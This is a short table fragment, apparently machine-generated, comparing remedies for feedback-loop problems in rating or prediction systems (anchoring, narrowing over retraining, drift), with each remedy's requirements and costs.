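| Reverse the pull of a displayed rating | Anchoring | The prediction each user saw and the size of its pull | Random errors grow about 1.5 times, and unaffected ratings become wrong |
| Add fresh human labels | Narrowing over repeated retraining | A steady supply of unassisted labels, including some from unusual users | Continuing labour, with a much larger supply needed if the tool always shows its top answer |
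| Keep old data | Random drift and forgetting between rounds | An archive with provenance | Old labels go out of date, privacy rules may limit storage, and a steady bias still builds up |
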